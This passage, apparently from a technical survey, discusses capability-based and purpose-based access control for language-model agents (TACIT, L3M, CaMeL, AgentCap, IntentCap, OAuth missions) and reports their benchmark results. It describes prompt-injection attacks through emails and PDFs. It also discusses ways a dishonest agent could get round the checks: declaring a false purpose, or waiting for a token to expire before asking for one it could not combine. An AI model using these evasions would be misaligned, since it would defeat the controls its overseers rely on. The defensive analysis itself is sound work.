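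Disabling the forwarder revokes the agent's access, but the agent still holds its reference to the forwarder. Miller and colleagues therefore grant some truth to what they call the Irrevocability Myth, the claim by many researchers that capability systems can't revoke access.

Miller and Shapiro think the mistake comes from counting permissions. By that count, the agent never had permission to use the mailbox, so there was nothing to revoke. The same count would mislead a security officer who investigates a break-in and asks for a list of every program with access to the mailbox. The agent, which works through the forwarder, would be missing from the list because the manager's program followed good practice and gave it less than full access.

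Assuming the worst of every program causes the opposite error. Revocation then looks impossible, because the forwarder might hand the agent a direct reference to the mailbox. The forwarder is a few lines of code, and reading them shows that it never does this. Miller and Shapiro therefore argue that an analyst has to consider permissions together with the behaviour of the programs that enforce a policy. Those programs are often short enough to check, even when the program they restrict is too complex to understand. This is encouraging for restricting language models, which nobody can check by reading.

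### Confinement and its critics

In 1973 Lampson posed the confinement problem, which is how to run an untrusted program on private data without letting it leak the data. Miller and colleagues argue that capability systems can solve it, because a program can pass a capability only to an object for which it already holds a reference. An agent without a reference to any outside program therefore can't share anything with one. Miller and colleagues use the name "Confinement Myth" for critics' claim that capability systems can't solve the problem because any program with a capability could pass it to any other.

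Miller and Shapiro compare confinement to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer doesn't trust. The calculator may give wrong answers, but it has no wires, so it can't send the buyer's figures back to the manufacturer. In the software equivalent, the manufacturer supplies only code, packaged in an object called a factory that holds no references to anything outside. The buyer uses the factory to start the program and supplies every reference the program begins with. She has to trust the factory's few lines of code, but she doesn't have to inspect the manufacturer's program.

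This works only if the customer starts the program herself. When the manufacturer runs the calculator on its own website, she can't tell what else it is connected to. Many language models also run on their developer's computers, and the text of every email the agent reads goes there, so Hempel and colleagues had to assume that the company supplying the model doesn't collude with the attacker. Miller and Shapiro also leave out covert channels, such as a program that signals a secret by varying how long it takes to answer.

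The best-known technical argument against confinement came from Earl Boebert in 1984. He considered a system with a secret level and a public level. Programs at the secret level may read public files but not write to them, and programs at the public level may write upward but not read secrets. Miller and colleagues retell his attack in three steps:

1. A program at the public level holds a capability to write to a public file, and it stores a copy of that capability in the file itself.
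2. A program at the secret level reads the file, which the rules allow, and finds the capability there.
3. It uses the capability to write secrets into the public file.

"Capability Myths Demolished" accepts that Boebert's attack works wherever a program can send a capability by any route that carries data. Its remedy is for the system to treat reading data and reading capabilities as separate operations, and to let only data cross between levels. Most capability systems already separate the two operations. Jonathan Shapiro, one of the paper's three authors, and Sam Weber had formally proved that controlling them separately is enough to enforce Boebert's rules.

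The third claim Miller and colleagues reject, the Equivalence Myth, is that access control lists and capabilities are the same because one stores the columns of Lampson's matrix and the other the rows. The matrix shows who has access at one moment but not how that access may change, so two systems with the same matrix can later grant different access. The direction of the references also matters, because an access control list must name the programs on it, which leads administrators to prefer names that last, such as user accounts. An office agent would probably get one account for all its work. A capability list can belong to a single run of the agent and disappear when the run ends. Miller and colleagues admit that this difference is partly a matter of custom, since Lampson's model would allow a separate row for every running program.

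In "Capability Myths Demolished", Miller, Yee and Shapiro concede that access can't be revoked or confined if a capability works like a house key, which its holder can copy and give to anyone. Their replies to these objections depend on treating capabilities as object references, which they call the true model because all the major capability systems they knew of used them. That was a fair reason for operating systems in 2003, but a language model handles everything as text, so a capability that takes the form of a secret string can be copied like a key. This matters for the capability tokens that some agent systems now use.

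### Capsicum and seL4

Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a version of Unix, without replacing the rest of the system. It builds on file descriptors, the references that the shell passed to "cat". A program first opens the files and connections it needs, then enters capability mode with a system call. From then on the kernel, the core of the operating system, refuses any request that relies on a global name, such as a file path or a network address. The program can use only descriptors that it already has, derives from those, or receives from another program. It can reduce the rights on a descriptor but not increase them, and neither it nor any program it starts can leave capability mode.

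Capsicum suits the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. A tool for writing notes can open the notes folder and then enter capability mode. After that, it can't open anything outside the folder, even if the agent gives it a path to the payroll. Capsicum can't restrict what happens on a remote server, though. If a tool holds an open connection to a mail service, the service controls whether a request on that connection can delete mail.

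seL4 is a complete kernel built on capabilities. It is very small, and programs running on it need a capability for each piece of memory they use and each channel through which they communicate. In 2009 its developers in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as a formal specification says they should. Later proofs show that, in a correctly configured system, the kernel prevents a program from changing or reading data that its capabilities don't cover. For some processors the proofs also extend to the compiled machine code.

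The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and the original proof also assumed that the start-up code and some low-level assembly code were correct. They don't rule out timing leaks or cover the programs that run on the kernel or the choice of who gets which capability.

### Harm with the right capability

The main objection to capabilities is that they limit which objects an agent can use, and how, but not what it uses them for. An agent can therefore do harm with only the authority its job requires.

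In Hardy's version of the compiler story, the compiler needed STAT but not BILL, so a narrower grant solves the problem. Miller and colleagues simplify the story by having the compiler write the billing records itself, which means it needs access to BILL. They say the trouble is that it uses this access "for the wrong purpose". They would give the compiler one capability for billing and have it accept another from the customer for debugging. They add that this works as long as the compiler uses each one as intended. It is reasonable to expect that of a compiler whose programmers wanted it to work, but not of an agent that lied about its purpose.

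Supporters of capabilities can reply that such an agent holds too much authority, and that the system should give it smaller objects and weaker rights and make every grant revocable. Suppose an agent pays invoices from an account holding £80,000. This month there are 40 invoices, including three forgeries worth £1,500 in total. A dishonest agent with a capability for the account can take all £80,000. The manager could instead give it a capability for a payment object that pays each of the 40 invoices at most once, for the stated amount and to the stated payee. The agent could then wrongly pay out at most £1,500, whatever it intends.

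The manager could remove the remaining £1,500 by checking every invoice and issuing capabilities only for the genuine ones. But if spotting forgeries was part of the agent's job, she has now done that part herself. Let *N*(*x*) be the payments that the job calls for when the facts are *x*, including the facts about which invoices are genuine. The manager doesn't know *x*, so for the agent to be able to do the job in every case, she must grant a set *G* that satisfies

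*G* ⊇ ⋃ *N*(*x*),

where the union covers every *x* she considers possible. A dishonest agent can then make any payment in *G* that isn't in *N*(*x*) for the actual facts. Smaller objects and weaker rights can shrink *G* down to the union. To shrink it further, the manager must find out more about *x* or accept that an honest agent will sometimes be unable to do what the job requires.

Narrow capabilities give less protection when the harm lies in what the agent writes. A capability can limit an agent to sending one reply to one customer, but that reply might still quote the wrong price or include another customer's address. An intermediary object can limit the reply's length or block links, but judging whether the text is accurate takes much the same skill as writing it.

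Revocation helps only after someone notices a problem. An agent with a false stated purpose can behave well until it takes the one action that serves its real purpose. If that action is a payment, it may clear before the manager revokes access. Limits on the number or value of uses apply even when nobody suspects anything. However, the manager has to set them high enough for a busy month, so a dishonest agent can use the full allowance in a month when legitimate work needs little of it.

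## Capabilities in systems that run language-model agents

An agent that works with capabilities can still misuse one by following instructions in a stranger's email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a small formal example. An agent that summarises mail holds two tools, Inbox for reading messages and Fetch for retrieving things. An email contains an instruction to call Fetch, and the agent obeys. A monitor that checks only whether the agent holds Fetch allows the call.

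The repair in the example is to shrink the agent's set of tools, *C*, as it reads. After any untrusted text,

*C* becomes *C* ∖ *R*,

where *R* is a fixed set of tools to withdraw. If *R* contains Fetch, the agent loses Fetch by opening the email, and the injected call fails. An honest call fails too, for instance if the manager wanted the agent to retrieve something the message mentions. Several research groups have built systems that try to keep more of the agent's usefulness.

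### Programs that list what they can reach

An agent usually makes one tool call at a time, and a permission check covers only that call. Reading a private file and contacting a cloud service may each be fine, while sending the file's contents to the service may be harmful. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent write a short program in Scala 3. A compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs.

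In their system, TACIT, a capability is an ordinary value in the program, such as a handle for a file. Every value also has a type, which tells the compiler what kind of thing it is, and in TACIT the type lists the capabilities that the value might use. If *f* is a capability for the notes file, a function that writes text to that file has the type

`String ->{f} Unit`

where `Unit` means that the function returns nothing of interest. The list in braces may include too much but never too little. A function with an empty list is pure, so it can calculate but can't write a file, print or contact anyone.

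Confidential data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. To work on the contents, the agent hands the wrapper a function. The wrapper accepts only pure functions and returns the result in a new wrapper. With a wrapped salary list, it works like this:

1. The agent hands over a function that adds up the salaries. The function is pure, so the compiler accepts it, and the total comes back wrapped.
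2. The agent hands over a function that copies the list into the notes file. Its type mentions *f*, so the compiler rejects the program.
3. The agent prints the total. The user's screen shows the number, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

The agent can also send wrapped text to a trusted model on the user's computer. This lets it have a confidential contract summarised without seeing the contract or the summary.

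Types also limit how long access lasts. A capability for a folder exists only inside the block of code that requested it. *LACUNA* (2026), which uses the same Scala feature, shows the compiler rejecting a function that would let a capability be used outside its block. Redell's forwarder needed a switch to cut off access later, but here no code can keep the reference after the block ends.

Odersky and colleagues assume that the model running the agent may cooperate fully with an attacker. They trust the compiler, the program that runs the compiled code, the local model and a library of about 1,000 lines. They don't cover timing leaks, so an agent could still leak one bit by making a calculation run longer when a secret has a certain value. The types also don't restrict outside programs that the agent starts.

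The main test used a software project with a directory of secrets. It paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injection attacks, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output in any of the 131 trials, for either of two models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The result is reassuring, but the test measures only what the wrapper is designed to prevent, on files that somebody had already marked as secret.

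The agents performed about as well when writing Scala as when making ordinary tool calls. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. On a set of software repairs, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. At most 8% of the programs needed correcting before they would compile.

Odersky and colleagues claim that any harmful injection must either move private data to the wrong place or trigger a capability that the agent lacks. But hidden text that gets a payment agent to redirect a payment uses a capability the agent holds, and it need not involve anything marked secret. Types can also restrict the values that go into an action. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent's program may write to disk only data of a type called `Trusted`, which it can get only from a bibliography database, so the agent can't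 save a reference it made up.

### L3M's effect classes and tokens

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) also plan for a model that follows any instructions in hostile text. Their system is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove theorems about their code.

A person first writes a grant for the agent, listing such things as folders, code branches and internet hosts. When the agent starts, L3M creates one token for each kind of authority in the grant and none for the rest. Only the module that defines a type of token can create one. L3M also sorts everything a tool can do to the outside world into effect classes, such as reading files or using the network, and every operation in a class takes a token as an argument. The network operation looks roughly like this:

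`fetch : NetCap → HttpRequest → result`

`NetCap`, the network token, lists the hosts the agent may contact. The web-fetching tool uses only the network class, so it can't access files. It checks the address against the token's list before sending anything, and the code that deals with the operating system checks it again. If the agent has no `NetCap`, L3M doesn't offer it the tool.

An agent in L3M can write new tools for itself, but these tools cannot give it new access. Each tool must declare the effect classes it uses, so a person can see what it can do without reading the code. L3M loads the tool only if its code contains no unsafe constructs, uses nothing it hasn't declared, and needs no token that the agent lacks.

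It can also create child agents, and L3M refuses any request for a child with a wider grant than its parent's. Budgets follow a similar rule. If a parent with limit *L* lends amounts ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on to its children and has *r* left, then

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + *r* ≤ *L*.

Eisenach and colleagues have proved this for one round of loans, but not for a whole run. They note that their other theorems cover individual checks rather than a session. They rely on the build process, rather than a proof, to stop code from forging tokens. They also warn that an agent that can read a password and publish to a repository can publish the password. TACIT's wrapper addresses that case if someone has marked the password as classified.

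Claude Opus 5 was given three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks to test how much work an agent can do under capability-based access limits.

| Set-up | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command shell | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or self-written tools | 24.3% |

Without a shell, the agent has only tools whose effects L3M can undo or that a token limits in advance. Eisenach and colleagues say this agent could do about two thirds of what the shell allowed. That figure counts tasks. Counted by successful attempts, the agent managed 18 without the shell and 34 with it, a ratio of just over half. Self-written tools let the agent complete one more task. The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell is probably due more to tuning than to permissions, since nobody has yet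 tuned L3M.

Eisenach and colleagues also describe a way to keep hostile text from the agent that has the authority. An agent sorting bug reports runs a program instead of opening the reports itself. The program gives each report to a fresh sub-agent with no project files or network access, asks whether the report describes a fault in the parser, and passes on only "yes", "no" or "unclear". A malicious report can take over the sub-agent, but it can send at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the sorting agent, as long as timing and failures reveal nothing more.

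### CaMeL: planning before reading

Most office work needs the isolated model to return more than one word. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets that model return any value it finds. Willison, whom TechSpot credits with coining the term "prompt injection", wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that after two and a half years of little progress, CaMeL "finally bucks that trend".

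Suppose the office manager asks for the price list to go to the address given in the last email. Following TechSpot's account of the design, CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. A planning model sees her request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that gets the last email, finds the address in it, and sends the price list there.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
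3. The interpreter that runs the program records that the address came from the email.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter can use that record to block it or ask the manager to confirm.

If the email also contains the instruction "forward the salary list", nothing happens, because the program was complete before either model read the email. CaMeL uses the word "capabilities" for the labels it attaches to values. Each label describes a piece of data, and the interpreter uses it to decide where the data may go. Unlike the capabilities of Dennis and Van Horn, these labels don't let a program that holds them do anything.

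The sender of the email can still supply an attacker's address. CaMeL fixes the steps but not the values that go into them, so safety depends on the rule in step 4. Some requests can't have a fixed plan. If the manager says "do what the supplier asks in his email", the steps depend on the email, and any resulting call breaks the rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that the model should generate tool calls only from trusted inputs. *SPA* (2026), a later design, is just as strict. It calls its planner once per request, before any tool runs, and never shows it what the tools return.

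*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes CaMeL's overhead, since using two models roughly doubles the number of calls. At the speeds OpenAI published for GPT-4, checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Odersky and colleagues object that CaMeL's programs can't define their own functions, and that a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text.

They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks with attacks planted in the data, and compared the results with the ones that CaMeL's developers had published. Across two models and 1,926 attack trials, each system let one attack through. TACIT's was arguably not a failure. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that recommended another, and AgentDojo counted the mention as a success for the attacker. The shares of ordinary tasks completed differed much more:

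| Tasks | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT and CaMeL comparable, but CaMeL did better on office work with o4-mini-high, and TACIT did better on travel with Gemini.

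CaMeL prevents the email from changing the plan, but if the planning model itself has another purpose, it writes a plan for that purpose, and only the interpreter's rules limit the damage. TACIT and L3M don't depend on the planning model being honest.

### AgentCap's signed tokens

All these systems keep capabilities inside a program or an interpreter. Agents that work with many separate services often need something they can send over a network, and a secret string is easy to copy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use a signed token that is of no use to anyone but the agent it names. It contains thirteen items:

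*τ* = ⟨*j*, *u*, *a*, *r*, *i*, *s*, *θ*, *q*, *e*, *b*, *P*, *G*, *ρ*⟩

Here *j* is the token's number, *u* the agent and *s* the session. The token permits action *a* on resource *r* for at most *b* calls, from time *q* until time *e*. The declared purpose is *i*, and *θ* is a score for how far the system trusted the agent at the time. *P* lists the tokens the agent had to hold already, *G* lists the groups of permissions it may not combine, and *ρ* points to an entry in the audit log.

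A policy engine decides whether to issue the token and signs it, so changing any item invalidates the signature. A gateway in front of the tools checks the signature, the time, the number of calls remaining, and whether the agent presenting the token is *u*. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose keeping the secret keys in a separate module, so that the model never sees them and hidden text can't make it reveal them.

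In AgentCap's sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must first obtain a token for checking the balance. AgentCap also records which values came from the user's task and which came from untrusted text. Under this policy, it rejects a payment recipient that appears only in untrusted text.

An agent can pass a token on to another agent if the new token, marked with a prime, satisfies

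*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*,

where *d* is how many more times agents may pass it on. The number of calls and the lifetime can shrink, and *d* must. The action and resource stay the same, so an agent with a token for a whole folder can't pass on access to one file. Dennis and Van Horn's "grant" operation could remove rights from the copy. Subramanian and Sengupta's scheme is more flexible too. In their example, an agent planning a $5,000 holiday gives a flight-booking agent a budget of $1,500 and permission to hold seats but not to pay for them. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also lists the destinations to which the holder may send data.

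The groups in *G* are for permissions that are dangerous only in combination. A customer-service policy might forbid an agent from holding both a token for sensitive records and a token for outside messages in the same session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote such a policy for eight permissions and forbade six of the 28 possible pairs. Using their analysis tool, they confirmed that no allowed pair joined sensitive data to an outside channel. They also found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other.

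The rule applies to permissions that the agent "already" holds. If an expired token no longer counts, an agent could read a record, wait for the token to expire, and then request one that lets it send a message while the record is still in its context.

AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score by 30% after each refusal or suspicious result. Three such events reduce the usual starting score of 0.8 to 0.274, and the system cuts the agent off. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, so even one refusal would block new payments until 79 normal calls had restored the score. The rule can therefore block payments by an honest agent that makes a mistake, but not a dishonest payment by an agent that has behaved perfectly until then.

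Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a similar collection:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss on tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

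Each test was run once. The AgentDojo policies were written with knowledge of the task descriptions, though they were fixed before testing. Writing such policies would be harder for a company that doesn't know what its staff will ask for. Some of the attacks that still worked only needed the agent to write text, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool-call argument that the policy didn't protect, or came in through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

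### What a signed intent field proves

AgentCap calls the declared purpose *i* an "intent", and the signature covers it along with everything else in the token. It is easy to read more into this than is there. A valid signature proves that the policy engine recorded a statement of this form:

*In session* s *at time* q, *agent* u *asked for action* a *on resource* r *and gave* i *as its purpose.*

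It also proves that the policy allowed that purpose for that permission. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that it doesn't prove *i* was true, since the model supplies the purpose itself.

The record of an agent's declared purpose is still somewhat useful. The agent can't get a token under one declared purpose and later use it under a different one, and it can't change the declaration afterwards. If it declared "pay a bill" and the accounts show no bill, an investigator has a signed false statement and knows which agent made it.

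But an agent can easily state a false purpose. In the AgentDojo tests, each tool's description listed the purposes the model could give. For a payment, these were "paying a bill" and "sending a payment", and the second also describes any theft by bank transfer. None of the five smaller experiments that tested AgentCap's parts separately covered the purpose check, so nobody knows how many attacks it stopped. Against an agent that lies, the useful parts of the token are its limit to a single payment, its 30-second lifetime and its protected recipient, none of which depends on what the agent says.

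In Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal, the user signs the first token, which can include the purpose as one of its conditions. The signature shows that the purpose came from someone with the user's key, which is better evidence than the agent's word. But although the airline can compare the fare with the $1,500 limit, because both are numbers, it has no similar test for whether the trip is a holiday. Subramanian and Sengupta would rather the airline didn't know, to protect the passenger's privacy.

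### A PDF that chooses the repository

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a user who picks two PDFs and asks an agent to extract their tables, save them as spreadsheets and report the work as an issue in the software repository `org/proj`. An issue is an entry in a project's list of problems and tasks. One PDF contains hidden instructions to create the issue in `attacker/repo`. The agent is allowed to create issues, and its tool call specifies the repository as text, so if the agent copies the wrong name, the tool sends the report to the attacker.

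The agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The PDF supplies the repository name and the agent's own credentials supply the authority, so whoever wrote the PDF can use a permission they never had. A list of allowed tools doesn't prevent this, because creating an issue is allowed. The same thing can also happen by accident if the extraction tool returns everything as one long text and the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository name.

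An agent that held a capability for `org/proj` and no other repository couldn't make this mistake. But somebody has to create that capability, and until the user types her request nobody knows which repository it should be for. Zheng and colleagues' system, IntentCap, creates one for each task. They call it a lease, and each part of it must come from a particular source:

| Source | What it may decide | In the PDF task |
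|---|---|---|
| The user's request | goal, files, destinations, approvals | the two PDFs and `org/proj` |
| Workflow instructions | the procedure | extract, save, report |
| The tool's description | how to call the tool | the form of a request to create an issue |
| Tool results and file contents | observed values | the figures in the tables |

A language model drafts the lease and must point to where the repository's name appears in the user's request. A checker made of ordinary code looks there, finds `org/proj`, and allows one issue, after which the lease expires. A draft that names `attacker/repo` has nothing in the request to point to, so the checker refuses it before the tool runs. Even an attacker who controls the model completely can only use it to propose leases, and a lease can never allow more than the user did. The PDF may still supply the text of the issue, because its contents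 belong there.

Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events from AgentDojo, InjecAgent and two other collections through the checker. It wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events, and the leases covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. When they removed the distinction between the four sources and treated everything as equally trustworthy, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. Merging the sources in pairs caused between 1,662 and 1,928 wrong acceptances. At least on these events, correct refusals clearly depended on keeping the sources separate.

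The IntentCap paper describes its evaluation as preliminary. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against a live agent from start to finish, or how much the checks slow the agent down. Nor does it test attackers who know how IntentCap works and target its weak points, which are the labelling of sources and the drafting of leases. Zero errors on old recordings is little evidence that IntentCap would stop such attackers. Labelling is already difficult when a user pastes a document into her own message. As a precaution, IntentCap doesn't let the pasted text choose destinations, so an honest request to "use the repository named below" may fail.

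Users can also let the document determine where the agent acts, for example by asking the agent to report each fault to whichever project the PDF names. The lease then has to cover every project that the PDF might name, just as the manager's grant had to cover every invoice that might be genuine. And a lease for the right repository, like any narrow capability, doesn't control what the agent writes there.

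The "intent" in IntentCap is the user's request, so a false declaration by the agent doesn't affect IntentCap. However, like Zhu and Wang's system, IntentCap needs a user's request that the agent can't write or alter.

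## Access by purpose, and who vouches for the declaration

A purpose profile requires less than IntentCap does. The system needs only the name of an approved purpose and someone's word, possibly the agent's, that it applies. Database researchers developed this kind of access control in the 2000s to help companies keep their promises about personal data. A company might promise to use customers' details only for billing and for fixing problems with their service. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun and Li, 2008) points out that such a promise doesn't specify who may see the details. Ordinary access control depends on who is asking, so it can't enforce the promise.

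An early standard called P3P let a company publish its website's purposes for collecting data in a form that a browser could compare with the user's preferences. It did not make the company's own systems follow those purposes. In 2002, Agrawal and colleagues proposed to fix this with Hippocratic databases, which store the purposes alongside the data. One table records, for each column of personal data, what the company may use it for, which outsiders may receive it and how long the company may keep it. Another records which purposes each database user may act for. LeFevre and colleagues later applied such limits to single cells of a table, so that each customer could decide who saw her data and for what purpose.

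### A tree of purposes

Byun and Li arrange the purposes in a tree, with general purposes above more specific ones, and let a label forbid purposes as well as allow them. Their example company uses this tree, where "D" stands for direct marketing and "T" for marketing by third parties:

```
General-Purpose
├─ Admin
│  ├─ Profiling
│  └─ Analysis
├─ Purchase
├─ Shipping
└─ Marketing
   ├─ Direct
   │  ├─ D-Email
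   │  │  ├─ Special-Offers
   │  │  └─ Service-Updates
   │  └─ D-Phone
   └─ Third-Party
      ├─ T-Email
      └─ T-Postal
```

Each piece of data carries a label with two sets of intended purposes, an allowed set *A* and a prohibited set *P*. Write *A*↓ for *A* together with everything below it in the tree, and *P*↕ for *P* together with everything above or below it. Someone who requests the data does so for an access purpose *p*, and the system grants the request if

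*p* ∈ *A*↓ − *P*↕.

The rule includes everything below *A* because allowing a purpose also allows its special cases. It removes everything above *P* because a general purpose includes the forbidden one. If a customer allows every use except third-party marketing, an employee can't get the customer's address for "marketing", since that could mean third-party marketing. The employee can get it for direct marketing.

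Byun and Li's second example allows Admin and Direct and prohibits D-Email. The rule works out as follows:

1. *A*↓ contains Admin, Profiling, Analysis, Direct, D-Email, Special-Offers, Service-Updates and D-Phone.
2. *P*↕ contains D-Email, Special-Offers, Service-Updates, Direct, Marketing and General-Purpose.
3. Taking the second set from the first leaves Admin, Profiling, Analysis and D-Phone.

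The printed answer mistakenly leaves out D-Phone. The rule doesn't remove D-Phone, because it is beside D-Email in the tree, neither above nor below it. The company may telephone this customer, but an employee has to request the number under "D-Phone" and can't use "Direct". Although the label lists Direct as allowed, direct marketing includes email.

A company can attach labels to a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell. An employee adds the purpose to the end of a query, as in `SELECT income FROM customer FOR marketing`, and the system rewrites the query so that it returns only data whose labels permit that purpose. In one of the sample tables, John lets the company use his income only for administration, Paul allows every use, and Jack allows every use except third-party marketing. A query for marketing returns only Paul's income, while a query for direct marketing also returns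 Jack's. Declaring the narrower purpose returns more data, which is appropriate as long as the employee uses the data only for that purpose.

Prohibitions override permissions, so a company can use prohibitions to comply with a law whatever a label allows. For children under 13, the sample label on a name allows General-Purpose and prohibits Admin and Marketing, which leaves only Purchase and Shipping. The label on a child's web log allows only Admin and also prohibits it, so nobody may use the log for anything.

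### Three ways to determine the purpose

The rule compares a purpose with a label, so it protects the data only if the purpose is the real one. Byun and Li consider three ways for the system to determine the purpose. Users can state it with each request, which is simple but, as they admit, "requires complete trust on the users". The company can register each application for a purpose, which works if the application can do only one kind of job. Or the system can infer the purpose from the circumstances. If someone in the shipping department opens a customer's address in a particular program during business hours, the purpose is presumably shipping. Byun and Li expect that it would be hard to make such inferences both accurately and efficiently.

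The second and third methods don't suit AI agents well. Byun and Li rule out the second method for complex applications that use data for several purposes, and a general office agent is one. The third method relies on circumstances that the agent partly controls, such as which tool it uses.

Byun and Li use the first method and add a check on who may claim which purpose. The company authorises roles to claim purposes and can attach conditions. In their example, some members of the email marketing team send customers news about services. An administrator gives those people the attribute "Update-Info". The administrator then authorises the team's role to claim the purpose Service-Updates if the user has that attribute and the time is between 9 am and 5 pm. If a colleague without the attribute declares the same purpose, the system refuses.

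Suppose a customer has allowed the company to use her email address only for service updates, and one of the authorised employees wants to send her a special offer. At 10 am he declares "Service-Updates". His role allows him to claim that purpose, he has the attribute, the hour is right and her label allows it, so the system gives him the address.

Write *C*(*u*) for the purposes that user *u* may claim at that moment, and *L*(*x*) for the purposes that the label on item *x* permits. The system grants the request if

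*p* ∈ *C*(*u*) and *p* ∈ *L*(*x*),

where *p* is the purpose he declared. His real purpose doesn't appear in either condition. The check establishes that someone in his job may make this claim, and it would give the same result whether the claim was true or false. Byun and Li also leave aside where the data goes once the system has released it.

The check does limit what a false claim can gain. A user willing to lie can get item *x* only if *C*(*u*) and *L*(*x*) share a purpose, so a shorter list of claimable purposes keeps more data out of reach. The limit is weak for the office agent, because it does all three jobs from one account and must be able to claim all three profiles. The check passes whichever profile it declares. With a separate agent for each profile, no agent could get another profile by declaring it falsely, though each could still misuse its own.

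### Reading the purpose from the workflow

Roles can't distinguish between purposes that belong to the same job. Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard (2009), in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, give the example of a physician who reads a patient's file in the same role, once for treatment and once for research. They propose to determine the purpose from the workflow, which is a set of tasks carried out in a particular order to reach a goal. A medical test is for treatment if it is a step in treating a patient, and for research if it is a step in a study.

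In their system, a policy officer designs the workflows and assigns a purpose to each. In a simple one for treating a patient, a nurse reads the patient's file at reception, a physician reads it during the examination, and the physician reads it again and adds to it when writing a prescription. To get access, a user asks to start a workflow with particular people and a particular file. A monitor then lists every access that the workflow might involve and checks that:

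- each person has a role that the task allows;
- the file belongs to the right category of data;
- the workflow's purpose is one that the file's label allows.

If any access fails, the monitor refuses to start the workflow, even though the step that needs that access might never have run. Jafari and colleagues argue that a workflow that stops partway can no longer be said to serve its purpose. They also consider checking each task as it begins, which would let more workflows start but risk stopping some partway.

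A workflow can also capture a promise that a purpose label misses. When a customer gives an online bookshop her address for delivery, she means delivery of her book, not of any goods to anyone. Her permission could apply only to the run of the workflow that delivers the book. Jafari and colleagues suggest this as an extension but don't build it.

Users don't declare a purpose in this system, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that it can "reliably determine the purpose" of an action. But a user still chooses which workflow to start. The physician who wants a file for research could start the treatment workflow for that patient. This is harder than adding a false word to a query, because he must fit his request into a process that involves other people, and he gets only the data that the treatment requires. But once he has read the file, he can use what he learned for his research. He is in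 much the same position as the harvesting agent that exports a record only when billing calls for it.

The method also requires someone to design the workflow in advance. A company that fixes an agent's steps beforehand gives up much of the reason for using an agent. CaMeL partly addresses this, since its planning model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. A monitor could check each step of that program as Jafari and colleagues describe. But the planning model, rather than a policy officer, would then state what the workflow is for, so the system would again rely on a model's unverified statement of purpose.

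### A person approves the task

Several proposals from 2026 have a person approve the agent's task. One of the most detailed extends OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's account at another service without learning their password. In OAuth, an authorization server asks the user for consent and then issues the app an access token, which the app presents to the service.

In basic OAuth, an app asks for broad kinds of access called scopes. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) lets it describe the access in detail, such as permission to post accounting entries of up to $500. McGuinness (2026) notes in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* that such a request describes the access but not the task it is for. Because the server receives no statement of purpose, a false one can't mislead it. However, the agent can still ask for more access than its task requires,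 and the user may approve it.

McGuinness proposes to record the task as well, in what he calls a Mission. His main example goes through these steps:

1. The agent describes its task, which is to reconcile the third quarter's invoices and post adjustments under $500.
2. The authorization server works out what access the task needs. Here that means reading invoices issued from July to September and writing journal entries of up to $500 each.
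3. A person, called the Approver, sees a description of that access and agrees to it.
4. The server records the task and the access, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each that would expose any later change.
5. The agent obtains tokens that last five minutes and can't exceed the approved access. If someone revokes the Mission, the server stops issuing them.

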